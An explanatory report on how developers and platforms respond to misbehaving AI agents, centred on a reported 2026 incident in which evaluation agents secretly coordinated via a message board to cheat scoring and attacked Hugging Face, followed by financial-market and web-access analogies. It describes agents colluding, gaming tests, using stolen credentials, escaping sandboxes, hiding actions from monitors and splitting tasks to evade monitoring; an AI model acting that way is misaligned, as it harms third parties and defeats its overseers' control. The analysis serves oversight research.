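In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit known software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another.

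Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

About 1,200 agents used the main unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it.

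Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. They did not rely on these answers, because they believed that a second check of their transcripts would disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer improperly. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but the agents' belief in it led them to look for more ambitious ways to cheat, including the attack, rather than deterring them. In DeepMind's experiment, by contrast, agents cheated because they stopped believing they would be detected. A threat of detection may therefore be of little use when an agent has no honest way to succeed.

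The main board appeared late on 8 July. The attack intensified early on 11 July, and within hours the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### The agents that did not join

About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the board attacked, and about 500 did not. Those 500 can't all be counted as refusals, because many may have finished too early or arrived too late to take part. Wijk and colleagues looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined. At most about 53 agents in this group did not join, so most of the 500 were outside it.

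Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused altogether, after it judged that another agent's activity was malicious. A second agent declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway, sometimes because their peers were doing it.

An agent's ethical objections also did not reliably predict its other behaviour. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The second agent has the same name as the one whose discoveries had made it possible to get into Hugging Face, so they were probably the same agent.

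A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, but none did. Some thought it was outside their task, some saw no easy way to do it, and others reported problems to the message board instead.

This contrasts with DeepMind's 24 whistleblowers, but the two cases differ in too many ways to identify the cause. DeepMind gave its agents a feedback channel and told them they were peers at a scientific conference. Every agent had access to the library, including those with no interest in cheating. Anderson points out that the OpenAI agents that found the board were mostly those already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI also believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to one another.

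### Could OpenAI have told them apart?

OpenAI could probably have identified the main board's users in the more than two days between the board's creation and the rapid growth of the attack. In the final investigation, a simple text search for the board's location returned 1,196 transcripts from the relevant dates. But someone had to know that the board existed to run that search, and nobody seems to have been looking. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests. Wijk and colleagues confirm that, for one of the two models, the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests were off. They think the filters would probably have blocked many of the attackers' actions, but they did not test this.

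Use of the board predicted who would attack with a precision of about 58% (700 of 1,200 agents). If OpenAI had suspended every agent that used the board, it would have stopped about 500 that never joined the attack. These agents had still broken the rule that they should work alone, and most messages on the board were about cheating. They are false positives only if the offence is the attack rather than the unauthorised communication. The suspension would not have affected the great majority of agents in the test, which never used the board.

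Picking out individual attackers would have been much harder. At least 96 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, although the investigators found only small trials. Agents could post under any name, and one admitted to accidentally impersonating another. The investigators traced 93 of a sample of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, but they did this weeks later and needed a large amount of computing. The whole investigation used about $400,000 in free credits.

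When nearly everyone in a group offends, a blanket control on the group is almost as selective as a perfect detector. Once the attack was under way, suspending all 533 established users would have had a precision of over 90%, so better detection of individual offenders would have added little.

OpenAI had already tried a broader measure. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, it paused some evaluations, worked on the security hole it had found, and replaced the system agents had been using to communicate, which erased an earlier message board. OpenAI restarted the experiments on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the following afternoon.

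These findings have limits. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details, though Wijk and colleagues say that every important omission is marked. There was so much text that they had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. These analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Both the count of 700 attackers and the finding that agents almost never tried to alert humans depend on this automated reading.

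### When offenders share a model

Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws lessons from the attack and two other incidents. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs. In the other, a hacking group used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and assign them to other instances of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the campaign from the individual tasks. Anderson concludes that a group can be unsafe even when each member looks safe, and that methods designed to check one agent often won't work on a group.

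He also warns that failures are likely to be correlated, so if one instance misbehaves in a particular situation, other instances of the same model may do the same. This would justify a wider response to a single offence, such as stopping every instance in the same environment, and is also a reason to use a different model as the monitor. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, but DeepMind's experiment shows that the correlation can be much weaker. Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 refused to use it, although all 38 shared a model and core instructions. Stopping every agent for prover-theta's offence would have punished mostly honest ones.

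Anderson's prediction that rogue groups will tend to develop more ambitious goals is more speculative. He argues that agents with ambitious goals need more help and so have more reason to recruit others. He concedes that the evidence from the OpenAI case is mixed, since those agents stayed focused on their test.

His last lesson is that training agents to resist bad influence from other agents can create other problems. Agents trained to cooperate may join in a group's misconduct. But after Anthropic trained Claude to withstand adversarial agents, Claude lied and formed cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks.

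### How the developers responded

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the 2026 incidents mainly by pausing some of their work. Several pauses involved *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trial and error.

| Response | What stopped | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | use of frontier models in research clusters | whether a run could execute code |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | the internal model behind most of the attack | identity of the model |
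| OpenAI, August | reinforcement learning, for two weeks | latest models intended for deployment |
| OpenAI, August | largest planned reinforcement-learning run | size of the run |
| Anthropic, August | higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | risk of the environment |
| OpenAI, September | training, evaluation and internal use, for 11 days | most capable models |

All of these measures were narrower than a total shutdown. But each applied to every agent in a category regardless of conduct, so it stopped well-behaved agents along with any offenders.

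The first pause selected runs by their access and spared those that could not execute code. These runs posed less danger, so it made sense to spare them without asking whether any particular agent was honest. OpenAI said it was raising security standards in its research environments, at great cost and with delays to research.

The measure closest to punishing an offender was deactivating the internal model, which ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. Deactivation also stopped any instances that had done nothing wrong. It did not affect GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran most or all of the remaining attackers and was already in public use.

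OpenAI said it needed the August pause to strengthen and test its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, added that the largest run would wait while smaller-scale work continued. tbreak notes that customer services were unaffected because the pause covered only training.

A pause limited to models intended for deployment was an odd match for the attack, because the internal model behind most of it was never intended for production. The agent that caused the September pause also ran on a research model. Such a pause would not specifically target these models, but it could still help indirectly if the time went into securing environments that all the models shared.

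Anthropic announced its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August. Choosing by environment means the developer doesn't have to predict which agents will misbehave. It can continue the safer work while it repairs the settings where misconduct would do the most damage. But it has to judge the risk of each environment correctly, and OpenAI's agents got out of one that was supposed to be isolated.

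In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these agents escaped their restricted environments, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

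A lasting restriction then replaced the pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an offline environment for training and evaluation. Like human approval of large transfers, it restricts a dangerous action instead of the agents. By late October 2026, training had resumed under this restriction.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether any of the pauses were worthwhile. OpenAI has not published a figure for the lost work or an estimate of the harm prevented, so nobody can apply the break-even formula. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, quoted by tbreak, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary measures can work without government oversight.

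Outside checks have so far been partial. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood earlier in the year found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

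The incidents that became public may also be unrepresentative. Clark describes another, revealed by outside researchers, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German wiki, partly to share answers to their task. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but few of those incidents have detailed public accounts. Without such accounts, nobody can tell how often these groups include agents that object, or how often a narrower response would have been enough.

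## Natural experiments in automated financial markets

Stock exchanges have dealt with automated agents for much longer than AI developers have. Trading programs with different owners and aims compete there within fractions of a second, subject to flat fees, penalties for particular conduct, and trading halts. When a new rule takes effect on a known date, economists can compare the market before and after it, which makes the rule change a *natural experiment*. They can also estimate what the rule cost other traders, because exchanges record every order and price. The programs in the older studies did not run on language models, but their owners had money at stake and could change them in response to a rule.

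### Canada's charge on every message

On 1 April 2012, IIROC, the body that monitors Canadian stock trading, introduced a fee for every message, meaning each trade and each submission, change or cancellation of an order. IIROC had previously charged only for trading volume. The new fee was meant to recover its surveillance costs, not to punish anyone.

Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared trading in the shares of 248 companies in March 2012 with trading in April 2012. They classified 94 of 3,516 trader identifiers as message-intensive because, in February, these were in the top 5% for both total messages and messages per trade. On average, each of the 94 sent 250,000 messages and made 5,000 trades a day. Together they sent 82% of all messages, so the average message-intensive trader owed more than 160 times as much in message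 fees as the average trader outside the group, although the rate was the same for everyone.

Most of the 94 were probably *market makers* rather than cheats, which makes the high burden ratio less impressive. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, so that others can trade immediately. The gap between the two prices is the *bid-ask spread*. Suppose a market maker offers to buy at $19.99 and sell at $20.01, and bad news lowers the share's value to $19.95. If the market maker doesn't cancel its offer to buy in time, somebody will sell to it at $19.99. A fee on cancellations makes it more expensive to keep prices up to date, and market makers can protect themselves by widening the spread.

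The 94 traders sent about 31% fewer messages in April, while the number from everyone else barely changed, falling from 3.1 million a day to about 3.0 million. Spreads widened by 9%. The market makers stayed, and their share of trading by value rose slightly, from 18.3% to 18.8%.

The table shows how the averages changed from March to April, in hundredths of a percent of the share price. A *market order* trades immediately at the best available price, while a *limit order* stays in the market at a price its owner has set.

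| | Small investors | Institutions | Message-intensive traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spread paid on market orders | 7.0 → 7.3 | 5.7 → 6.2 | 5.1 → 5.6 |
| Price move against limit orders within five minutes | 10.7 → 11.9 | 8.8 → 10.1 | 8.3 → 9.3 |
| Return by the end of the day, all trades | −3.9 → −6.4 | 2.4 → 3.5 | not reported |

Small investors did not pay significantly wider spreads, but their returns fell because their limit orders did worse. Institutions earned more on market orders, possibly by trading against outdated prices, though their overall return did not change significantly. The message fee reduced small investors' returns even though brokers did not bill them for it directly.

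A revised abstract of *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012), still listed under its original date, changes part of this account. It reports that spreads widened by 13% and that small investors paid 9% more in spreads. Institutions that used market orders paid almost 29% more to complete large trades, so they no longer appear to have benefited. Both versions report that messages fell by 30%, market-wide spreads widened and small investors were worse off.

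Other research supports parts of this. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found that high-frequency traders' daily messages fell by about 20% after the change. *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that speakers on a regulatory panel at a Toronto conference that May expected traders to get over the initial "sticker shock" and adjust. But Malinova and colleagues cite a study by Lepone and Sacco that found wider spreads on a smaller Canadian exchange over 19 months, so the effect was probably not just a reaction to the first bill.

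The message fee may not explain the whole change. The value of trading in the average share fell by about a quarter from March to April, and the study had no comparison group of unaffected shares. The reform also raised the charge on a typical trade from an estimated 2.2 cents to about 5.5 cents. The message fee was only about 0.022 cents per message, so the average message-intensive trader, at 50 messages per trade, paid 1.1 cents in message fees per trade. The exchange paid that trader a rebate of more than 60 cents on a typical 200-share limit order.

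Malinova and colleagues think such a small fee had a large effect because traders did not know in advance how small it would be. Each trader's bill depended on how many messages everyone else sent, and IIROC did not publish the totals. If a few large traders had withdrawn, the rest could have faced much higher costs. The rules exempted registered market makers, but not firms that did the same work informally.

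### Italy's levy on rapid cancellations

In March 2013, Italy introduced a charge that depended on conduct. It applied to computer-generated orders that a trader changed or cancelled within half a second, according to Markets Media's *Volumes Predicted to Plummet as FTT Takes Hold in Europe*. Capelle-Blancard (2015), in *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?*, gives the formula for the threshold. The levy is due when a trader's ratio for one share on one day exceeds 60%:

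(cancelled + changed orders) ÷ (entered + changed orders)

Suppose a program entered 100 orders, changed 20 and cancelled 70, all within half a second. Its ratio was 90 ÷ 120 = 75%, so it owed the levy. If it had cancelled only 40, the ratio would have been 50% and no levy would have been due. The rate was 0.02% of an order's value. On a €10,000 order that was €2, thousands of times the Canadian charge for a message.

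Rapid cancellation is ambiguous evidence of misconduct. A manipulator may quickly cancel a burst of orders it never intended to fill, but a market maker may cancel just as quickly because the news has changed. Italy's levy was triggered by conduct but exempted market making as a recognised role. A program whose owner knows the formula can also stay just below the threshold, at 59%, like SWARM's threshold dancer.

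The published evidence doesn't show what the levy did by itself, because it started at the same time as a much broader tax on share purchases. Capelle-Blancard compared about 100 Italian shares with 120 German ones from 2011 to 2013. The combined taxes caused a small, temporary fall in trading on the exchange, but had no lasting effect on spreads and did not increase volatility. Trading outside exchanges, where the tax rate on purchases was higher, fell substantially. In January 2026, Italy doubled the levy to 0.04% (DWF, *2026 budget law key tax changes*). It doubled the tax on share purchases on the same day, so a new before-and-after study could not separate their effects either.

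The Italian exchange's own penalty is easier to assess because it began almost a year before the taxes. From April 2012, a firm that entered more than 100 orders for every trade paid between €0.01 and €0.025 for each order above the limit. Capelle-Blancard found no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. Friederich and Payne had found that the value of trading fell, but Capelle-Blancard could reproduce this result only over four months, not over a longer period.

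The Italian result looks better than the Canadian one, and the threshold may be part of the reason. Canada's message-intensive traders averaged about 50 messages per trade, so a typical one would have stayed below the Italian threshold. But the penalty may also have been too weak to matter. It was capped at €1,000 a day, so a firm paying the top rate would reach the cap after 40,000 excess orders and could send the rest for free. Capelle-Blancard measured market quality, not manipulation, so his results don't show whether the penalty stopped any manipulation.

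### Halting a market, a share or a firm

After American share prices fell by 22.6% in one day in October 1987, the financial industry adopted market-wide circuit breakers. Their stated purpose was to give traders more opportunity to assess information during extreme price movements, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020). Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% now trigger the American circuit breakers.

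South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, has triggered many trading halts recently. If the index falls 8% or 15%, trading stops for 20 minutes and a 10-minute auction follows. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The halt on 7 July 2026 was the sixth of the year and only the twelfth ever (India Infoline, *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker*, 2026). The eighth of the year came on 29 July (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026), and another followed on 15 October.

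Korea also has a narrower control called a *sidecar*, which suspends orders from trading programs for five minutes while other trading, including trading by hand, continues. It can apply to buying or selling alone. In February 2026, the exchange suspended program buying on the smaller Kosdaq market after futures prices rose by more than 6% (Kim, 2026, *Buy-side circuit breaker activated on Kosdaq after sharp surge on Thursday*). A sidecar treats every affected program alike, whatever it has done. It also isn't always enough to prevent a full halt. On 7 July, the exchange suspended program selling at 10:23 a.m. and still had to halt the whole market at 1:51 p.m.

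An exchange can halt trading in one share and leave the rest of the market open. Euronext, a European exchange group, sets a band of permitted prices for each share. If an order would push the price outside the band, the exchange can fill only the part of the order that stays inside, or halt trading in that share and restart it with an auction. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) describes this rule and reports that high-frequency traders accounted for about 80% of the value traded in its sample. The exchange halts trading without identifying who caused the price movement, so honest traders in that share have to stop too.

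The most selective trading halt applies to a single firm. On 4 July 2025, India's market regulator, SEBI, barred the American firm Jane Street from trading and froze $567 million of its funds. SEBI accused it of manipulating share indexes through positions in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other prices. According to Business Recorder, Jane Street called the trades "basic index arbitrage", which means profiting from price differences between related markets.

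Trading in options, one type of derivative, then fell by about a third on India's largest exchange and by 36.4% on its rival. Reuters' *India stock exchange derivative activity slips by a third* (2025) quotes an analyst who blamed the absence of Jane Street, a primary supplier of liquidity. A halt aimed at a single firm can therefore affect many others. The size of this effect is uncertain because prices were unusually calm and SEBI had already tightened the rules for the whole options market. Some of the lost trading may also have been the alleged manipulation.

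A lighter sanction had a temporary effect earlier in 2025. After the exchange sent Jane Street a caution letter, the firm almost completely stopped trading for two to three weeks, according to a press report cited in Geojit's *Impact of Jane Street saga on volumes*. A warning can work this quickly when it goes to an identifiable firm with a business to protect.

### Rushing to trade before a halt

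If traders expect a halt soon, they may hurry to sell before it starts. Their selling lowers prices further and makes the halt more likely, which economists call the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility and trading both jump as prices near the threshold, and reports support for these predictions in market data.

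In January 2016, a new rule in China stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. Both halts occurred on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the rule the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to higher volatility. The thresholds were so close together that traders who resumed after the first halt had good reason to fear the second.

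The four American halts of March 2020, during the pandemic, are harder to interpret. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the 7% threshold. On three of the four days, however, they then stayed close to that level for most of the day. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to sell. It also found that trading costs fell and prices became more informative afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility and wider spreads immediately after reopening, but also more buying of the hardest-hit shares.

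The acceleration that the Golub Center describes is weak evidence of a magnet effect, because prices fell far enough to trigger a halt on every day in the sample. A better comparison would include days when the news was similarly bad but prices stopped short of the threshold. The US rules also gave traders less reason than the Chinese rules did to panic about being unable to sell, because the first halt ended after 15 minutes and the next threshold was six percentage points below the first.

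A halt can also give people time to correct mistakes. In South Korea, traders can cancel existing orders during a temporary halt but cannot enter new ones, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). A firm whose program has misread the news can therefore withdraw its orders before trading resumes, but only if someone checks the program during the 20-minute halt.

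Some designs try to weaken the incentive to rush. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* uses a mathematical model to argue that a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026), a design for exchanging assets between blockchains, gradually tightens withdrawal limits and other terms as risk rises, instead of shutting everything down at once. Users who expect tighter limits could still hurry to withdraw.

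*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates language-model traders in a market where a fast, rule-based control outside the models halts trading after an unusually large price movement. With 400 agents running on DeepSeek and a threshold of three standard deviations, the control caused an average of 0.6 unnecessary halts per hour in calm markets. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced this to 0.2 but gave less protection. Agents running on Gemini triggered 2.4 unnecessary halts per hour at the lower threshold, because they bought whenever prices dipped and so moved the market more. An operator would therefore have to adjust the threshold when the mix of models changes.

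The same simulations tested a loss limit on individual agents. An agent stopped trading once it had lost 3% of a full position, which kept the group from amplifying a fall in prices. The agent kept its holdings, which mattered because hundreds of agents selling at the same limit would deepen the fall. Another control required agents to have a second source before acting on a headline. When every agent followed this rule, a fake headline did not move prices, but when the rule missed a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in at least 80% of runs.

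### From trading firms to AI agents

An operator of an AI marketplace could repeat Canada's mistake by charging for every message. The charges would be highest for agents that have to communicate constantly, such as brokers that match buyers with sellers or monitors that check other agents' work. If those agents did less, their customers would also be worse off, even though the customers wouldn't be charged directly. Charging only above a high threshold, as in Italy, would spare more of these agents, and exempting recognised roles would spare the rest. But the operator would then have to check who performs those roles, to stop spammers from registering as brokers.

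The Indian case suggests checking how much others depend on a suspected agent before suspending it. If one agent handles a third of a marketplace's deliveries, the operator could first arrange a replacement or let the agent finish its existing jobs under supervision. An agent that is stealing could keep doing so during the delay, so this approach makes most sense when the operator can limit the harm from the suspected offence in the meantime.

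The financial controls also depend on institutions that most AI marketplaces lack. In Canada, traders reach the exchange through licensed brokers, and every client with direct access must have a unique identifier. SEBI could name Jane Street, freeze its money and order it to stop, and the firm could contest the order. An agent with no deposit and no known owner could return under another name. Even good identification has limits, since Malinova and colleagues could not tell whether a message-intensive program was trading for its owner or for a client.

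Measurement would also be harder. Traders in the same share see the same public price, so economists can calculate within minutes how much a late cancellation cost. AI agents often sell one-off services, such as research or programming, whose faults may take weeks to appear. To measure how much value honest agents lost after a new rule, a marketplace's operator would need to record abandoned jobs, delays and the quality of finished work, as well as messages.

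## Access rules for AI agents on the web

Anyone can send a request to a website without going through a licensed broker, and the site receives only the sender's network address and whatever else the sender chose to include. Site owners use several methods to block automated visitors or admit some of them. Most of these methods sort visitors by what they are or claim to be, rather than by what they have done.

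### Asking crawlers to stay out

The oldest method is *robots.txt*, a text file in which a site lists the pages that automated visitors should not fetch. An entry can name one program or cover all of them, so one file can hold both blanket and selective rules. The rules are only requests, and a program that ignores them can still fetch the pages.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), a survey of the top million websites, found that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of them fully disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's main crawler, and 9.1% fully disallowed Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Fewer sites disallowed the programs that fetch a page at a user's request (6.5% for OpenAI's and 6.1% for Anthropic's). So at least 4% of sites disallowed GPTBot but not OpenAI's user-driven program. Some of their owners presumably intended this difference, and others may not have known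 about the second program. Busier sites were stricter, with a quarter of the top thousand disallowing GPTBot. Some news sites disallowed every popular AI crawler except one whose owner had signed a licensing agreement with them.

Robots.txt burdens only the crawlers that obey it, because they lose access to pages that other crawlers can still fetch. If the crawlers that ignore it are the adversarial ones, its burden ratio is 0, which is worse than the flat fee's ratio of 1.

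*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested bots' compliance with three increasingly strict versions of a site's robots.txt file. The first set a 30-second delay between pages for all bots, the second limited most bots to one part of the site, and the third barred most bots from every page. The study compared each result with the same bots' behaviour under the site's ordinary file, because a slow bot can keep to a 30-second delay without reading the request. Bots were most likely to comply with the delay, which limited their speed but not the pages they could visit. A site owner may therefore get more compliance by asking bots to slow down than by asking them to stay away. Crawlers that collect data for search-engine marketing were the most compliant. The averages give more weight to bots that made more requests, so they mostly describe the busiest ones.

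### Checking addresses, behaviour and browsers

To enforce a rule, a site has to recognise the visitor. Requests normally carry a *user-agent string*, a label that names the software, and some companies also publish the network addresses their agents use. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes the weaknesses of both. Anyone can copy a label. An address often belongs to a cloud company that rents it to one customer after another, so an honest developer can inherit a previous customer's bad record. Buying dedicated addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the buyer still has to check them for a bad record.

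*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared sites' robots.txt files with how the sites treated visitors that declared themselves to be AI crawlers. Reputable news sites tended to act in line with their files. Misinformation sites had fewer robots.txt rules against AI agents and relied relatively more on active blocking. Of the misinformation sites that actively blocked both agents tested, only one also disallowed both in its robots.txt. At the others, a crawler that checked the rules first would have found no such ban and been blocked anyway, while one that gave a false label might have got in.

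Sites can also check visitors' behaviour, such as how fast they move between pages. These checks make the same kinds of error as the detectors described earlier. They are especially unreliable for an agent that works inside its user's own browser, because its traffic comes from the same address and software as the user's.

A *challenge page* requires visitors to pass a test before they can see the content. The visitor may have to solve a puzzle, or the page may run a script in the background to check whether the browser behaves like a normal one. At best, such a test separates people from programs, not honest visitors from adversarial ones. A researcher's archiving script fails it, while an attacker can pay people to solve puzzles. A blind person may also fail a visual puzzle, even though the page is meant to admit people.

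The surveys above give no false-positive rate because they count the sites that block, not the legitimate visitors those sites turn away. A site's logs don't easily supply one either, because someone who gives up on a challenge leaves much the same record as a program that could not pass it. A vendor that counts every failed challenge as a stopped bot will count that person too.

### Blocking by default

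In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that passes traffic between websites and their visitors, began blocking AI crawlers by default, so site owners who want them must now allow them. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare handles over 16% of global internet traffic and was the first major infrastructure provider to make non-human access opt-in for sites.

The case for blocking AI crawlers by default rests largely on Cloudflare's own data. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor that Google sent to a site. OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 per visitor, and Anthropic's fetched 73,000. Cloudflare sells bot-blocking services and benefits when crawlers look bad for publishers, so these ratios need independent confirmation. The ratios measure how little traffic publishers get in return for their content. They don't show that a crawler is attacking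 a site, since a crawler can follow every rule the site sets and still send it almost no visitors.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* also reports that, between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites actively blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. It's hard to know how many owners chose this, because once blocking is the default, a site can count as blocking AI even if its owner has never opened the settings.

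A site that blocks agents by default can admit some of them by listing them as exceptions on an *allow-list*. The news sites that admit only their licensing partner have an allow-list with one name. Because an agent's label is easy to copy, a site with a longer list needs a way to check that visitors are the agents they claim to be.

### One signed request from start to finish

*Web Bot Auth* is an attempt to provide that check. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote its main protocol. The IETF, which develops many internet standards, approved the protocol as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026, and it is still a work in progress.

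Suppose a company called Basket runs a shopping agent, and a customer sends the agent to a shoe shop.

1. Basket creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed place on its own web domain. The protocol requires no other registration and no prior contact with the shop.
2. The agent writes its request for a page and adds the location of Basket's key file, the identity of the key, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire. It signs these details together with the shop's domain name. Meunier and Major recommend that a signature last no more than 24 hours. The one in their sample request lasts about three.
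3. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches Basket's key file on the first visit and keeps a copy for later ones. It then uses the public key to check that the holder of the private key made the signature.
4. The shop applies its own policy to Basket's name. It can admit the agent, limit its speed or block it. If the key file is unavailable and the shop has no copy, the request counts as unverified, and the shop decides what to do with that too.

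The signature in step 3 links the request to Basket's key file. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". A swindler can publish a key file as easily as Basket can, then abandon the name and start again under another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because its purpose is to help sites recognise honest agents that want to be recognised. A domain owner can create subdomains for free, each with its own key file, so subdomains are cheap pseudonyms of the kind Friedman and Resnick analysed.

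Even a valid minimum signature doesn't guarantee that Basket sent the request. It covers the shop's name but not the page or the action, so anyone who observes Basket's request can attach its signature to a different request to the same shop until the signature expires. Signing the page and the type of request as well would limit this reuse, but doing so is optional.

Theft of the private key is more serious. The August version of Meunier and Major's draft has no way to revoke a key, so Basket can only delete it from the file and wait for each site to refresh its copy. Meanwhile, a shop could ban Basket for requests that the thief sent.

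A signature also identifies a service rather than a customer. The August draft forbids tying a signing key to an individual person. If one of Basket's 10,000 customers uses the agent to test stolen credit cards, the shop can learn only Basket's name from the signature. Banning Basket would block the other 9,999 customers as well as the thief, so the ban is a blanket control within Basket's customer base.

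### How many honest agents sign

How selective an allow-list is depends on which agents adopt signatures. In a hypothetical example, 950 honest and 50 adversarial agents visit a shop that admits any agent with a valid signature, and access is worth the same to every agent.

| Who signs | Honest agents blocked | Adversarial agents blocked | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 honest, 5 adversarial | 79% | 90% | 1.1 |
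| 900 honest, 5 adversarial | 5% | 90% | 17 |
| 900 honest, all 50 adversarial | 5% | 0% | 0 |

While few honest agents sign their requests, a rule that blocks unsigned agents is nearly a blanket ban. It becomes selective as more honest agents sign, but stops being selective once adversarial agents sign too. The shop then has to judge each name by its record, and it can learn very little from a name without one.

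Meunier and Major's August draft also warns against drawing conclusions from a missing signature. An unsigned request may come from a person, an old program or an evasive one. A site can still refuse unsigned traffic, and if many do, signing will be mandatory in practice.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose AI assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not permit Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

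Amazon also claims that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Looking like Chrome isn't always deceptive. Meunier and Major note that an agent may present itself as Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, so that pages display properly. But an agent can do that and still identify itself in some other way, so compatibility doesn't explain Perplexity's refusal to identify the assistant. More likely, Amazon had already decided to block the assistant, and identifying it would only have made that easier. If a site blocks every agent that identifies itself, requiring identification puts honest agents at a disadvantage.

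Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It accused the company of covertly entering customers' accounts, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity replied that internet users have a right to choose whatever AI they want. It said Amazon was suing to protect its advertising revenue, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for advertisements, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports. Both companies had money at stake, and neither accused Comet's users of trying to cheat.

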